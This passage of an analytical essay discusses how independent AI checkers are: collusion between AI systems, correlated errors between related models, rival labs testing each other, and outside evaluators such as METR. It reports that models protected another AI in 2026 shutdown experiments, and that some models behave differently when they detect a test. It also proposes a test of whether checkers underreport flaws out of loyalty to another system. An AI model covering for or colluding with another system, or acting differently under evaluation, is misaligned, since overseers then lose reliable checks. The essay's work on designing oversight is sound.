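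Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied that systems much smarter than people would cooperate if they all gained by it, whatever incentives their designers had set up. He argued that they could predict one another well enough to rely on one another, while humans could not predict them. Drexler answered that a general appeal to intelligence isn't enough to reject a promising approach. He claimed only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. That reasoning is fair, but a company would still have to find out which arrangements work.

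Other readers objected on more practical grounds that copies may have no reason to betray each other, that models deployed on the internet are hard to keep apart, and that large language models learn from much of the same text. Drexler agreed that designers must sometimes treat a group of copies as one source of information. He suggested that auditors could also restart a copy from a saved state and probe it repeatedly, which would make some deceptions unwise. Another objection was that narrow AI services would be either too weak to matter or general enough to be dangerous on their own. Drexler replied that his argument about collusion doesn't assume limited intelligence.

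*Cooperation with and between AGIs* gives Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of buying enough time to find a more stable solution. The author thinks someone who takes security seriously would accept their drawbacks, but doubts that a typical software developer would.

In the 2026 shutdown experiments, models from six companies protected another AI, which suggests that having different developers is not enough to make one system an independent check on another. The experiments don't refute Drexler, because the models did not have opposed objectives and most of his other conditions were also absent.

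### What each kind of separation removes

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested how much it helps to use less closely related models. In 18,000 tasks, one agent handed work to a second, and fixed rules scored both. When the two agents were copies of a small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for one of them reduced this overlap significantly. Once the models differed, choosing them from different companies made no further measurable difference.

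The second agent started from the first one's work, so some of the overlap in their errors may come from inherited mistakes rather than shared weaknesses. Still, the comparison suggests that using a different model is the main way to make the errors differ. The main benefit of using a different developer is that someone else controls the checker.

| Separation | What it can remove | What remains |
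|---|---|---|
| New role, same model | Conflicting instructions, and exposure to the first copy's reasoning | Every weakness and preference that training produced |
| Different training recipe, same base model | Habits learned in later training | The base model's blind spots, and a route for hidden traits to spread |
| Different base model, same developer | Much of that hidden route | The company's data, graders and control over both models |
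| Different developer | One company's control over both models | Common web text, and training on rivals' output |
| Human outsider | Shared training | Limited time, personal ties and dependence on the company for access |

Two developers that never cooperate can still produce related models, because each may train on web pages that the other's model wrote, or deliberately train on the other's answers. A human outsider doesn't have this problem unless they use the company's own model to search the evidence.

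Contracts could make the separation harder to undo. Under the legal design in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agreement can require several separately administered approvals and a checking component that runs on a different model from the agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends that the team training agents for performance not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. It also suggests rotating the checking models, as organisations rotate staff. But replacing a model with the next version from the same family may not change much.

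### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, an arrangement close to divided government. They published their findings that August. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, reasoning models were generally good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, which suggests that its judgment was not blindly partisan. OpenAI found that Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

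Anthropic said that designing such tests involves more choices than any one team could explore. This is a good reason to involve a rival, even if both companies are honest. But a rival also has commercial motives, so it may exaggerate a competitor's faults, as an opposition party does, or understate them in the hope that the competitor will do the same.

The exercise also depended on the companies' consent. In late July, before the findings came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but said it would continue to allow access for safety testing.

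Companies also bring in outside testers that don't sell competing models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams have used their own methods to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered risks including deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

### Outside evaluators and their right to publish

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, unusually deep access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including the unedited text of their reasoning. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

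In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. Outsiders can examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

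According to Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can redact non-public information from them. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

METR soon had to use that right. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) revealed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore knew what kinds of evidence were missing but could not check much of METR's reasoning.

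METR also disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A mild disagreement like this doesn't prove independence, but an evaluator that never disagreed would be more worrying.

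OpenAI followed in November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are weaker than German opposition rights in the most important respect, because the evaluators work by agreement with the companies they examine, while a quarter of the Bundestag can start an inquiry and demand evidence without the majority's permission. The evaluators are more like the FTC's minority commissioners, who, until Trump dismissed them, could publish objections but not outvote the majority.

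Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered with a flat no, a month before Anthropic announced the access. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it were held to the standards for accountants.

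METR's right to publish partly answers this criticism, because Anthropic can't simply suppress an unwelcome report. But that right doesn't let METR stop a model's release, or stay if Anthropic asks it to leave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

### The price of a more independent checker

A less closely related checker may be worse at the job. Using one may also expose secrets, because an AI company that audits unreleased work with a rival's model could be showing that work to the rival. The company could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but such a model may be weaker.

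False alarms can be a bigger burden than either. Suppose the online shop makes 10,000 software changes a year, of which 100 contain a flaw. The reviewer catches 90 of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound changes, or 495. An equally accurate auditor then examines everything the reviewer approved. If its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's, it will catch nine of the ten remaining flaws and wrongly flag about 470 more sound changes. If the correlation between the two systems' misses is 0.5, it will catch only four or five. Someone has to investigate every alarm, and people who have dismissed hundreds of false ones may dismiss a real one.

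### A way to measure independence

The shop could measure how independent its auditor is instead of guessing from the developer's name. It would give the reviewer and the auditor the same cases with known flaws, some real ones that came to light later and some planted by experts. It would then compare the share of all flaws that the auditor caught with the share it caught of those the reviewer missed. If the auditor catches 90% overall but only 45% of what the reviewer missed, it is half as useful as a second check as its overall score suggests.

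Correlation alone can be a misleading measure of whether one system checks another. Suppose the reviewer misses ten flaws in 100, and the auditor misses those ten and 20 others. The correlation is only about 0.5, yet the auditor catches nothing the reviewer missed. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that some common measures can reverse the ranking of two arrangements when the systems fail at different rates.

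The test requires many flaws. If the reviewer misses one in ten, the shop needs about 1,000 flaws to collect 100 misses, and the auditor's score on those misses would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Two checkers may also miss the same flaws because those flaws are hard to find. To see how much their relationship matters, researchers could have models from two families check each other's work as well as their own. Here is an invented result:

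| Share of flaws missed | Checker from family A | Checker from family B |
|---|---|---|
| In work by family A | 30% | 15% |
| In work by family B | 15% | 20% |

Checker A's miss rate is 15 points higher than checker B's on A's work and 5 points lower on B's work. These gaps differ by 20 points, and half of that, 10 points, is the average penalty for checking work from the same family. This calculation cancels out differences in the checkers' general skill and in how hard each family's flaws are to find. A score of zero would mean that checking their own family's work did not, on average, make the checkers miss more.

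A second round could test for something closer to loyalty. Researchers would tell the checker that reporting a serious flaw will lead to the other system's shutdown. They would then see whether the checker reports fewer flaws than before, and whether the drop is larger when the two models are related. The cases would have to look like ordinary work, because some models behave differently when they appear to detect a test.

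Neither test measures who controls the systems, so the shop should also find out who can retrain, instruct or switch off both, and whether anyone else has to agree. It would have to repeat the tests whenever either model changes, since a new version may have learned from the other's output.
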